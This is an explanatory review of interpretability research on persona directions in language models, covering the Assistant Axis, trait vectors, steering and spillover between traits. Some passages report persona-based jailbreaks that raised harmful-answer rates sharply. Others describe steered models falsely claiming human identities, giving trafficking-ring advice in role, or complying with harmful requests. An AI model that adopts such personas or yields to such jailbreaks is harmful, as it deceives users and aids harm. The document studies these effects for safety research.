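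The names of the roles suggest that PC1 measures likeness to the assistant, and the default assistant's position on it supports this reading. The team had each model answer the questions as itself and projected the average activation onto the components. On a scale from the lowest role to the highest, the default assistant lay only 3 per cent from one end of PC1, but between 27 and 50 per cent from the nearer end of each of the next nine components.

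The direction may exist before a model is trained as an assistant. The team took role-play answers written by the chatbot version of Gemma and gave them to the base version, which had learned to continue text but had no chatbot training. PC1 from the base model's activations had a cosine of 0.93 with the original PC1. But both versions read the same answers, and bards and analysts write very differently, so any good model of text might separate them. The test shows that the base model represents the distinction, but it doesn't show that the base model would produce the same range of characters unaided.

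The mix of role vectors may exaggerate the axis. The 275 roles yielded up to 463 vectors, so at least 188 roles in Qwen and 102 in Llama must have contributed both a full and a partial version. The two versions differ mainly in whether the model's responses identify it as an AI, so including both adds some variation in assistant-likeness to the data. The team did not repeat the PCA with only the full role-play vectors.

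Changing the list of roles can also replace assistant-likeness as the first principal component (PC1). *The Granularity Axis* (2026) applied PCA to 75 social roles in five levels, from micro to macro. PC1 explained 53 per cent of the variance in a Qwen model and 42 per cent in a Llama model, and it ordered the roles by social scale. The default assistant was near the third level in Qwen and the fourth in Llama, rather than at either end. The same ordering appeared in Qwen3-32B, one of the three models where assistant-likeness is PC1 when the list is a broad mixture of characters.

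### The same analysis with 240 traits

An appendix contains a result more relevant to spillover. The team reran the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, computing the trait vectors in the usual way and keeping a trait if at least ten pairs of answers differed by 50 points or more on the judge's scale. All but one trait passed in Gemma, and all passed in the other two models.

Trait PC1 runs from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Its loadings correlate above 0.81 between models, and at 0.93 between Gemma and Qwen. The later trait components also agree better between models than the later role components did, and no correlation for the first three trait components is below 0.70. PC2 separates analytical traits from intuitive ones in Qwen and Llama, and understated traits from expansive ones in Gemma. PC3 runs roughly from accessible to erudite.

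The number of components needed for 70 per cent of the variance sets a floor under the share of PC1, because PC1 explains at least as much as the average of the leading components:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 70% of variance, roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Lowest possible share of role PC1 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Components for 70% of variance, traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |
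| Lowest possible share of trait PC1 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 10% |

The true shares are probably well above these lower bounds. The traits are at least as concentrated as the roles in every model, and much more so in Llama.

The identity that links shares of variance to overlap gives rough lower bounds on the overlap between pairs of traits. If four components explain at least 70 per cent of the variance, their squared shares add up to at least $0.7^2/4 \approx 0.12$. The root mean square cosine between two different traits is then at least about 0.34. For Llama's seven components, the bound is about 0.26. Both bounds assume that the vectors have equal lengths and that centring removed little, and neither assumption is certain here. The bounds are still of the same order as the 0.44 from the list of 385 traits.

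Taken at face value, the geometry implies that making a model more flippant would also make it more impulsive and petty and less conscientious. The team did not test this. It never steered with one trait's vector while measuring the others, and its experiments used a direction related to trait PC1 but different from it.

### The Assistant Axis as a difference of means

That direction is the Assistant Axis proper, which the team defined at each layer as

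$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r,$$

where $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the mean activation when the model answers as itself and the $\bar h_r$ are the $R$ role vectors from full role-play. Its cosine with role PC1 is above 0.60 at every layer of the three models and above 0.71 at the middle layer. That is a close match, but as much as half of the squared length of the Assistant Axis may still lie outside PC1. PC1 describes how roles differ from one another. The Assistant Axis contrasts all role-play with the default, so it also contains whatever is peculiar to a model that has no part to play.

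The team recommends the difference of means because PC1 can have different meanings in different models. In Llama 3.1 70B, the team found that PC1 did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default assistant did not lie at either end. Steering along it gave ambiguous results.

Computing the recommended difference of means doesn't show that many traits load on it, because a difference of means exists in every model, whatever the structure of its persona space. Evidence that they do has to come from the match with a leading component or from the trait vectors themselves.

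The abstract of *The Assistant Axis*, as published at ICML 2026, makes a more modest claim than the abstract of the January 2026 preprint. The preprint's abstract described the Assistant Axis as the leading component of persona space. The published abstract mentions only an axis in the models' activation space and omits the sentence about pre-trained models. These changes may have been made only to shorten the abstract. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *assistant axis*, keeps the stronger description.

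The trait vectors suggest that the Assistant Axis and trait PC1 overlap only in part. In Qwen, the traits on the assistant side of the axis include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those on the opposite side include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. None of these six is among the ten most extreme traits on Qwen's trait PC1, but "grounded" is among the extremes of its PC2, opposite "metaphorical" and "artistic". Being like an assistant seems to combine at least a steady temperament and a plain style. The team gives no cosine between the Assistant Axis and trait PC1, so the extent of their overlap is unknown.

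*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found a similar but less clearly defined cluster of assistant traits using a different contrast, a direction for the user's role in a conversation. Most assistant-like traits pointed away from this direction, with accommodating, rational and cooperative furthest away. However, the cosines were modest, and a few traits expected of an assistant, including patient and deferential, pointed towards it.

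### Steering chatbots along the axis

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the team picked 50 roles near its assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually take on these roles while still describing themselves as AIs. The team added multiples of the Assistant Axis at a middle layer and asked the models who they were, where they came from and whether they were role-playing.

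Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to drop the AI identity. Qwen tended to present itself as human. As an economist it claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and as a debugger it introduced itself as an experienced developer named Alex Carter. Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. For example, as a statistician, Gemma called itself "a devotee of the statistical gospel".

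Pushing the model in a single direction thus changed its identity, personal history and prose style together, as we would expect if they share an axis. The team compared the axis with PC1, which had similar effects, but did not run a control with random directions of equal strength. Random directions seem unlikely to produce invented birthplaces, but some of the strangeness at high strengths could come from disturbing the model in any direction, as in the sycophancy experiment by Luo and colleagues.

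Steering towards the assistant made models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. On 1,100 combinations of these prompts and harmful questions, the unsteered models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time. Without the persona, they gave harmful answers to the same questions 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time. Steering significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers, while refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The steered models usually still addressed the topic but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist, steering changed its suggestion from destroying equipment to boycotts.

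A model can become more like an assistant without becoming better behaved. In one example from the appendix, Qwen played the head of a trafficking ring and was asked about finding targets. When steered, it gave an answer that sounded like advice on recruiting staff, including interviews and reference checks, and never objected to the question.

Measurements of the refusal direction, along which activations shift when a model declines a request, fit this pattern. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives its cosine with the Assistant Axis as −0.12 in a Llama model and −0.06 in a Qwen model. Both values are small, and because they are negative, a push towards the assistant would not directly add refusal. Refusal, a familiar chatbot habit, therefore lies almost entirely off the axis, at least at the layer measured. Steering along the axis might still change refusals through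 its effects on later layers, which the cosine doesn't measure.

### Steering base models

The experiment that bears most directly on correlated traits used base models. The team took the Assistant Axis from the chatbot versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of their base versions. Base models don't take turns in a conversation, so the team gave them sentence openings to complete, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". It collected 400 continuations per opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the jobs and traits in the continuations into categories.

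Steering towards the assistant made the speakers in these continuations more likely to have supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to have a religious or spiritual purpose. In both models, speakers also described themselves more often with traits related to agreeableness (friendly, kind, helpful). They mentioned extraversion (energetic, outgoing) and neuroticism (anxious, stubborn) less often in Gemma, and openness (creative, curious) less often in Llama.

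A single direction taken from the chatbot therefore shifts several self-described traits in a model never trained as a chatbot. This is evidence for a shared axis, but it has two weaknesses. The judge recorded at most three trait categories per continuation, so a rise in agreeable words can crowd out other categories even if the model's tendency to mention them has not changed. The traits are also self-described, and a speaker who claims to be kind may not act kindly.

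Agreeableness increased in both models, but the accompanying declines in other traits were not common to both. Using role PC1 instead changed the side effects again, with Gemma's self-descriptions tilting slightly more towards conscientious traits than agreeable ones. Predicting side effects would therefore require loadings from the particular model and direction.

### Movement during conversations

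A model can also move along the axis without any steering, which *The Assistant Axis* calls "persona drift" (unrelated to drift in the sense of an average change across edits). In the paper's experiment, three other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding, and mostly did so in those about writing. They moved away from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature.

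A model's place on the axis mostly reflects the user's latest message, so the movement is less gradual than the name suggests. The content of that message predicted the position of the next answer well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous answer ($R^2$ of 0.10). Practical questions can bring a model back to its normal range. In one case, Qwen had accepted the role of a broker in insider trading, and a series of requests for explanations brought it back. It then refused half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport.

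The short conversations here may make coding look safer than it is. *ContextEcho* (2026) observed persona changes in long agentic coding sessions. It measured them partly with a judge's scores and partly with a test that used no judge, which checked whether a model told to output a single command did so without preamble. Both measure behaviour, so they don't show whether the activations moved along the Assistant Axis.

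### What a single axis leaves out

The role space covers only about a fifth to a third of the variance in activations on ordinary chat, and the Assistant Axis is one direction in that space. This doesn't count against the axis as a description of character, because most of the remaining variance probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers. But it limits what the axis can show about an edit, since fine-tuning can shift activations in any direction. A model whose position on the axis is unchanged may have changed a great deal in other directions.

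The axis may also combine several mechanisms. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, examined Gemma-3-4B-IT with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many have a recognisable meaning. The model answered as itself, answered as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote stories. Of the middle-layer features that passed the team's filters, 44 were present both when the model spoke as itself and when it played a character, while only 7 were present both when it spoke as itself and when it wrote a story. The model seems to keep many of the assistant's features when it plays a character, and to add others.

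Steering with single features separated effects that occur together along the Assistant Axis. One feature made the characters repeatedly ask whether they could help, while they kept their own identities. Others replaced the character with the assistant, which commented on how it would play the part. Danilov and colleagues also found features that mark an immersed state, which sometimes appears when a user expresses strong emotion to the ordinary assistant. They propose that this state corresponds to movement along the Assistant Axis. If the axis is a sum of such features, editing one trait could change some of them but not others, and its side effects would then differ from those of steering along the whole axis.

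The axis also differs between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed it separately in 30 languages and found a mean cosine of 0.785 between pairs of the 29 languages other than Chinese. The Chinese axis had a mean cosine of only 0.509 with the others, and 0.62 with English. One possible but untested explanation is that the assistant's character in Chinese consists partly of following rules, since Qwen3 models decline or falsely answer politically sensitive questions in that language. Whatever the explanation, the low cosines are a reason not to apply loadings from English answers to Chinese ones.

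Fine-tuning changes both the answers a model writes and how it processes any given text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) isolates the change in the text by running the original model's answers and the fine-tuned model's answers through the original model. By this measure, one fine-tuned version moved only about 0.06 standard deviations away from the assistant end of the axis, while several versions trained on other data moved 0.48 to 0.54. The fine-tuned model's own activations could give a different result, so a claim that training left a model near the assistant end has to specify which model's activations were measured.

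All three models in the original study were dense models, which use all their weights for every token. None was trained in extended reasoning, and the team switched off Qwen's thinking mode. The team proposes testing reasoning models next, along with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

### Angels, demons and harmful answers

The team tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful behaviour, as it would if leaving the assistant's end made the model worse in general. They used two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 role prompts and one of ten harmless questions. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. For each of the 2,750 first turns, the team compared the first answer's position on the axis with the share of second-turn answers that were harmful.

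The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variance in that share. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, while further away some characters gave them often and others did not. A straight line describes this pattern poorly, because distance from the assistant seems to widen the range of possible behaviour more than it determines where a character falls in that range.

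In the clearest case, the angel and demon roles lie at a similar distance from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Making a model more angelic or more demonic could therefore produce similar shifts along the Assistant Axis. Predicting which traits would get worse would also require a direction that separates good characters from bad ones.

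## Good versus bad, warmth and competence

A valence axis is a direction that separates what people judge good from what they judge bad. People may call an angel good for being kind, an expert for being competent and a holiday for being pleasant, and a language model could represent these qualities with one direction or with several. If it used only one, making the model kinder would tend to make it more accurate as well. In the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, the warmer models made more factual errors.

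### How people judge character

Asch (1946) observed in *Forming Impressions of Personality* that people need only a glance or a few spoken words to form an impression of someone's character. To infer so much from so little, they must assume that certain traits go together. Psychologists call these assumptions an implicit personality theory. On one account, people arrange traits in a mental space with a few dimensions and expect a person's unknown traits to lie near the known ones.

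*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* describes a 1968 study in which Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan took people's judgments of how similar trait words are and applied multidimensional scaling, which draws a map with similar items close together. The map had two stable axes, one social and one intellectual, and each ran from good to bad. Psychologists now usually call them warmth and competence. Koch, Smith and colleagues divide warmth into friendliness and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness. A blunt but honest person scores low on friendliness and high on morality, so warmth may be more than one dimension.

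Other psychologists have argued for a single dimension. In 2007, Janek Musek proposed a general factor above the Big Five. People at its favourable end describe themselves as emotionally stable, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and open. Critics replied that the factor may instead reflect people choosing the flattering answer on every scale because they want to look good. In support of this, Martin Bäckström and colleagues found in 2009 that the factor shrank when they reworded the questions neutrally.

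The same doubt applies to a good–bad axis in a language model. Good traits may really occur together in the people and characters the training text describes, or writers may describe the ones they like as good in every way.

### Warmth and competence in 385 trait vectors

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* takes its human data from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. After filtering, the team had 414 scales and 2,000 characters, with a median of 26 raters per character–scale pair. In these ratings, two scales count as similar if the same characters score high on both. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the team extracted usable trait vectors for 385 of the scales, and two scales count as similar if their vectors point the same way.

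This gives two tables of 73,920 trait pairs, one from human ratings and one from activations, with a correlation of 0.765 between them. The correlation falls to 0.708 without pairs from the same chain of near-synonyms, and none of 10,000 random shuffles of the traits came close to 0.765. The tables agree best on scales with clear behavioural signs, such as empath–psychopath and bitter–sweet, and hardly agree on Coke–Pepsi.

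The two leading components of the trait vectors, with 37 and 22 per cent of the variance, separate different kinds of scale:

| Component | Scales with large loadings |
|---|---|
| PC1, intellectual competence | knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, factual–exaggerating, precise–vague, deep–shallow |
| PC2, warmth and mood | warm–cold, kind–cruel, forgiving–vengeful, joyful–miserable, sunny–gloomy |

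The team identifies these with the two axes from 1968 based on the labels of the scales with the largest loadings, but doesn't measure how closely the two sets of axes match. PC2 is also broader than "warmth" suggests, because it combines being kind with being cheerful.

Two evaluative axes emerged even though the team had told the language model that wrote the test scenarios to avoid any situation in which one response would be more ethical or imply greater competence. The precaution only partly worked, since 54 of the scales still had one pole with a clear ethical drawback.

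PC1 and the fictional characters named in the prompts each account for only part of the match. After the team removed PC1 from every vector, the correlation with the human table was still 0.61.

The team then tested the vectors on quoted lines from 256 characters that had not appeared in any prompt. It ran the lines through the model and projected the activations onto the trait vectors. For the median character, the profile correlated with the human ratings at 0.33 over all 385 scales, and at 0.40 over the 195 scales on which the model and the raters agreed best. In one failure, Little John's blunt lines gave a cold and self-interested profile, although raters consider him a warm companion. The vectors pick up how someone talks, which may differ from how that person behaves. An edit that makes a chatbot's sentences blunter could therefore register as a loss of warmth even if the chatbot is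 just as considerate as before.

These results come from one fairly small model, which the team did not steer. They show that the model's trait vectors are arranged much as people arrange traits, but not that the model uses this arrangement when it answers or that changing one trait would change its neighbours.

### How PCA can hide a good–bad axis

PCA found two components, each running from worse to better, but none for general goodness. A general good–bad axis could still exist as a direction between the two.

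Take a model with only two kinds of trait. All the intellectual traits have the unit vector $a$ and all the social traits have the unit vector $b$, each pointing towards its better pole, and the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is $r$. The natural good–bad axis is the direction halfway between them, because every trait has the same positive loading on it. If the list contains equally many traits of each kind, PC1 is exactly this axis whenever $r$ is positive, and the shares of variance are

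$$p_1 = \frac{1+r}{2}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

With $r = 0.2$, PC1, which is general goodness, explains 60 per cent of the variance. PC2 explains the other 40 per cent and runs from clever but cold to kind but dull.

If the researcher's list instead has 63 intellectual traits and 37 social ones, PC1 turns to within 13 degrees of $a$ and lies 26 degrees from the good–bad axis, although the model is the same. PC2 lies about 25 degrees from $b$. A researcher who names the components from the trait labels will now call them competence and warmth. With $r = 0$ and equal numbers of the two kinds of trait, each component explains 50 per cent of the variance, and any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would do equally well.

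The published shares show how much a hidden axis could carry. The variance along a direction at angle $\theta$ from PC1, in the plane of the first two components, is

$$p(\theta) = p_1 \cos^2\theta + p_2 \sin^2\theta.$$

An axis halfway between PC1 and PC2, which carry 37 and 22 per cent of the variance, would carry 29.5 per cent. An axis from clever and kind to stupid and cruel would therefore carry more variance than PC2 and three times as much as PC3, but it would never appear in the output of a PCA. The axis at right angles to it, from clever but cruel to stupid but kind, would also carry 29.5 per cent, so PCA gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

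To find a valence axis, a researcher needs to know which pole of each scale people consider better. The researcher could ask people to mark the better poles, point every trait vector toward them, and average the vectors. The resulting axis would have to be tested on scales left out of the average, because with 385 vectors in 3,584 dimensions, some direction will almost certainly separate the "better" poles from the "worse" ones even if those labels were assigned at random.

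Describing the plane as "warmth and competence" or as "goodness and a contrast" leads to the same forecast of spillover, because rotating the axes within the plane doesn't change how much two traits overlap there. The forecast depends on where the individual trait vectors lie. If kindness loads only on the warmth axis and diligence only on the competence axis, steering towards one will not raise the reading for the other, even though people approve of both.

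### Pleasant and unpleasant emotions

Among emotions, the first component does match valence, in the narrower sense of pleasant versus unpleasant. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* computed vectors for 27 emotions from a large collection of labelled comments, with neutral comments as the contrast. In Llama 3.1 8B, a weighted mixture of components correlated at 0.97 with the model's own pleasantness ratings of the 27 emotion words, little better than the first component alone. The mixture helped more with arousal, or how agitated an emotion is, raising the correlation from 0.54 to 0.87.

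The team also projected 44,728 English words onto the pleasantness direction, and the projections correlated at 0.71 with human pleasantness ratings. The correlation for arousal was only 0.23. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. It mapped emotions in two dimensions at each layer and compared the maps with human ratings of pleasantness and arousal. The match was significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and in 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

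Pleasantness and moral goodness are different, since grief is unpleasant but not immoral. The two may still overlap inside a model, because cheerfulness and kindness both had large loadings on PC2 of the 385 traits. The emotion studies and the trait study used different models, so one can't compute a cosine between their directions.

### A direction for what the model prefers

Models may also represent whether something is good from the point of view of whoever is speaking. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a direction in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They proceeded in three steps:

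1. They showed the model two tasks at a time, such as a mathematics problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one it chose to do. The pool of 6,000 tasks included harmful requests.
2. They gave each task a utility, a number chosen so that the differences between tasks best explained the model's choices.
3. They fitted a linear probe, $\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$, which predicts a task's utility $\hat{\mu}$ from the activation $x$ at the token that ends the user's message. The list of weights $w$ is the preference vector.

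On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. They were nearly as good for topics that the team had left out of the training data. The probe also gave different scores to true and false statements, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. The average scores for true and false statements were 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and about 1.3 in Qwen. The direction therefore seems to represent something more general than a preference for certain tasks. Gilg and colleagues also cite a study by Yi-Long Lu and colleagues that used PCA and reached a similar conclusion. It found that a single "Valence-Assent Axis" in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct controlled answers to questions about value, sentiment and truth.

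What counts as good along the preference vector depends on the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues put prewritten answers to harmful and harmless requests into Gemma's side of the conversation and measured the probe's score. For the default assistant, harmful answers scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones. When a prompt told the model to be a sadist called Damien Kross, they scored 1.15 higher. Similarly, when a prompt told the model to be a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher than true ones. A probe trained on a separate model's summary of the text did not show the reversal for harm, so the wording of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain it. But the reversal for harm appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the model's answer. In Qwen, harmful answers still scored lower than harmless ones, though the gap narrowed.

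### Steering preferences in other personas

The team tested whether the preference vector affects choices by adding it to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. In Gemma, this moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1 per cent at the most negative strength to 99 per cent at the most positive. Random directions of the same strength had no effect.

The vector came from the assistant's choices, but it also worked for the six other characters the team tested: the sadist, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences. On average, steering moved their chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5 to 95 per cent. Steering could make the sadist choose a helpful task, so the vector does not simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

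Prediction without steering was weaker but still worked across characters. When the assistant's probe was applied to the sadist's activations, its predictions correlated with the sadist's utilities at +0.24. This correlation is low but positive, whereas the assistant's own utilities correlated with the sadist's at −0.15.

Several findings limit how much one can conclude from this:

- **Fine-tuned characters.** The team fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist and applied the assistant's probe to it. The correlation with the sadist's utilities was −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted the assistant's utilities at only 0.05. On Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the original model's probe predicted the preferences of every fine-tuned character better than the original preferences did.
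- **Steering in the larger model.** In Qwen, steering moved choices by 6 percentage points, against 94 in Gemma, even though the probe's predictions were slightly better.
- **Other directions.** When the team removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 per cent of choices stayed the same. The vector can control choices, but the model can also make them without it.

The claims have also become more cautious. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas". A later version of the paper claims only that some preference information transfers.

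The preference vector is a poor candidate for a shared axis of good and bad traits. Steering towards the good end of such an axis should make any character kinder or more honest. But when Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a sadist prompt and asked it open questions, such as what makes a meaningful life, positive steering raised a judge's rating of evilness from 3.14 to 4.9 on a scale that starts at 1. Part of this rise may come from weaker refusals, since the unsteered model declined to play the role in one example. The default assistant's evilness rating stayed near the bottom of the scale, at 1.02, yet positive steering raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 0 to 65 per cent.

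If a direction makes the sadist crueller and the assistant more compliant, it represents something like approval or willingness. It can change behaviour a great deal without making the model's character better or worse.

### Valence and likeness to the assistant

None of these studies reports a cosine between the Assistant Axis and a valence (good versus bad) axis. A developer could use a model's position on the Assistant Axis to tell whether the model is getting worse only if the two axes pointed in nearly the same direction. The nearest published figure is the cosine between the Assistant Axis and a persona vector that points away from refusal, which *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports as 0.10 in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model.

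The trait lists give indirect evidence. The calm and methodical end of the leading trait component in *The Assistant Axis* resembles the competence axis of the 385-trait study, where diligent, factual and precise lie together. *The Assistant Axis* also lists the traits whose vectors are most similar to the default assistant's activation. These include calm and methodical in Gemma, educational and meticulous in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama. Competence is prominent in Gemma and Qwen, while Llama's assistant seems warmer.

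Being unlike the assistant overlaps with being bad in some models, but in others it mostly means being theatrical. In Gemma and Llama, the roles least like the assistant include the fool, the zealot and the narcissist, whom most people would call bad in some respect. In Qwen they include the poet, the pirate and the leviathan, and there is nothing bad about being a poet.

This would explain why the angel and the demon lie at similar distances from the assistant. Both probably speak in a grand style, unlike a careful analyst's, and differ mainly in warmth and morality. If so, an edit that made a chatbot colder could leave it close to the assistant end. One could check this with existing tools by computing the cosine between the Assistant Axis and the average of the better-pole trait vectors, using the same model and layer for both. One would probably have to repeat the calculation for each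 model, because the assistant's nearest traits vary so much between models.

The check should use average activations, not probe weights. Gilg and colleagues trained a separate preference probe for each of their seven characters, including the assistant. Probes trained on one character predicted the others' preferences fairly well, but the mean cosine between the probes' weights was only 0.09. As the team explains, two probes can pick up the same information with very different weights, so a low cosine is weak evidence that they pick up different information.

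### Why traits come in bundles

Geometry shows which traits go together in a model, but not why. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation based on how language models learn. In its first stage of training, a model learns to imitate many characters, because predicting the next words of a story or a forum post requires inferring what kind of person is speaking. Later training picks out and refines one of these characters, the assistant.

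On this view, every training example is evidence about the assistant's character. Training pushes the model towards the sort of character who would give the example's answer, and towards everything else typical of such characters. Marks and colleagues write of two linked behaviours that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other".

A small example shows how this produces spillover. Suppose 40 per cent of the characters a model can play are kind and honest, 40 per cent are unkind and dishonest, and the remaining 20 per cent are split equally between the two mixed types. Training on kind answers makes every kind character three times as likely relative to the unkind ones. The share of kind characters rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the share of honest characters rises from 50 to 65 per cent even though no training example involved honesty.

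The general rule is simple when the edit is small. Let $a(c)$ and $b(c)$ be the levels of traits A and B in character $c$, and suppose that training on A multiplies each character's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta a(c)}$. The average level of B then changes by

$$\Delta b \approx \beta \, \mathrm{Cov}(a, b),$$

where the covariance runs over all the characters that the model might play. This has the same form as the geometric formula for spillover, with a covariance between traits in place of the dot product between their vectors. It is also close to what the volunteers' ratings of fictional characters measure, so if the explanation is right, human trait correlations should help to forecast spillover.

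However, evidence for the Persona Selection Model isn't necessarily evidence for a few shared axes, because the explanation doesn't require them. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to use archaic names for birds, which then stated that the United States has 38 states. Both behaviours suggest a nineteenth-century writer, but neither is related to warmth, competence or likeness to an assistant. Persona selection would explain spillover between two traits that share a specific source just as well as spillover along a valence axis.

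Under this explanation, context also matters. Providing insecure code suggests obedience if the user explicitly asked for it, but malice or incompetence if the user didn't. Marks and colleagues report that training on requested insecure code does not make a model broadly harmful. A single trait vector for "writes insecure code" would miss this difference, so a forecast would have to start from the activation shift that each set of examples produces.

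Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and warn that the most easily interpreted features may be the ones that models keep from early training, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The fine-tuned sadist may also be a problem for the account. If prompting and fine-tuning both select characters that the model already knows, a probe that works for prompted characters should also work for fine-tuned ones, and in Qwen it did not. However, the successful tests with the six prompted characters used Gemma, so the failure may be due more to the model than to the method of editing.

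The dispute over Musek's general factor is about whether virtues really go together in people or people only describe themselves that way. A language model learns whatever pattern its training text contains, whether or not it holds for real people. If writers tend to give their villains every vice, the model will learn that cruelty, dishonesty and laziness go together, and training it towards one of them could bring out the others.

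## Steering one trait and measuring the others

The spillover formula should work best when researchers add a known vector to the activations. They can then calculate how far the edit moves the reading for every other trait, so the only open question is whether behaviour changes to match.

### Nervousness and carelessness

Feng and colleagues tested this on one pair of traits. Their nervous and careless vectors had a cosine of 0.601, far more than chance would produce. They steered with the nervous vector alone, and a judge model scored the answers for both traits:

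| Strength of the nervous vector | Nervousness | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

As steering strength increased from 0 to 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18 per cent as much. The cosine is more than three times that ratio.

The choice of scale could explain much of the gap. On the logit scale that Hunter and colleagues use, carelessness rose 38 per cent as much as nervousness. At strength 1, the ratio is 24 per cent in points and 81 per cent in logits. The ratios from this one experiment therefore range from 18 to 81 per cent, which includes the cosine of 0.601.

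Comparing two ways of raising the same score avoids this problem. At strength 1, the careless vector raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8. If the two vectors are equally long, the nervous vector at strength 2 moves the carelessness reading 1.2 times as far ($2 \times 0.601$) as the careless vector does at strength 1, but it raised the score only to 18.2. Unequal lengths could explain this, but the nervous vector would have to be about a third as long as the careless one, assuming the logit of the score rises linearly with the reading. The cosine therefore probably overpredicts the spillover for this pair.

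### Why behaviour may not follow the reading

Because a trait vector includes whatever tends to accompany the trait, the model's behaviour may respond to only part of it. Let $w_B$ be the direction in which a small push raises the score for trait B fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. Steering towards A with strength $\alpha$ then changes the score for B by

$$S(A \to B) \approx \alpha\,(v_A \cdot w_B).$$

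The spillover formula assumes that $w_B$ points along $v_B$. Suppose instead that the nervous vector is $(1, 0)$, the careless vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and careless behaviour responds only to the second coordinate. The vectors have a cosine of 0.6, but adding the nervous vector has no effect on careless behaviour.

The strength of the response is also hard to predict from the vectors. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. The response also depends on the test, so a ratio of two traits' scores partly reflects the tests used to measure them. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.3 70B with Big Five directions and asked it to pick the five statements out of ten that suited it best. Steering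 towards extraversion reliably changed its choices but had limited influence on its open-ended answers.

Carelessness rose more than sixfold, so the mismatch doesn't show that nervousness and carelessness are independent. The two traits could still share an axis, because both vectors could load heavily on an axis that has little effect on careless behaviour.

A safety test of the same vectors suggests that the parts they don't share also matter. Feng and colleagues tested the model on harmful requests from a standard benchmark. It gave unsafe answers to 25.3 per cent of them without steering, 29.1 per cent with the careless vector and 21.1 per cent with the nervous vector. Any component the two vectors share would push the rate in the same direction, so the opposite changes must come from the rest of each vector. However, the team gives no error bars, and changes of about four points could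 be partly chance.

Feng and colleagues also looked for spillover between two traits they expected to be independent. They held the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At the best layer, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. Results were similar at four neighbouring layers. The team takes this as evidence of causal independence. That is reasonable for this pair, but it is little evidence about other pairs. Their outgoing and careless vectors, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.635, and their calm and dependable vectors 0.751.

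### Five agentic traits that changed the same behaviour

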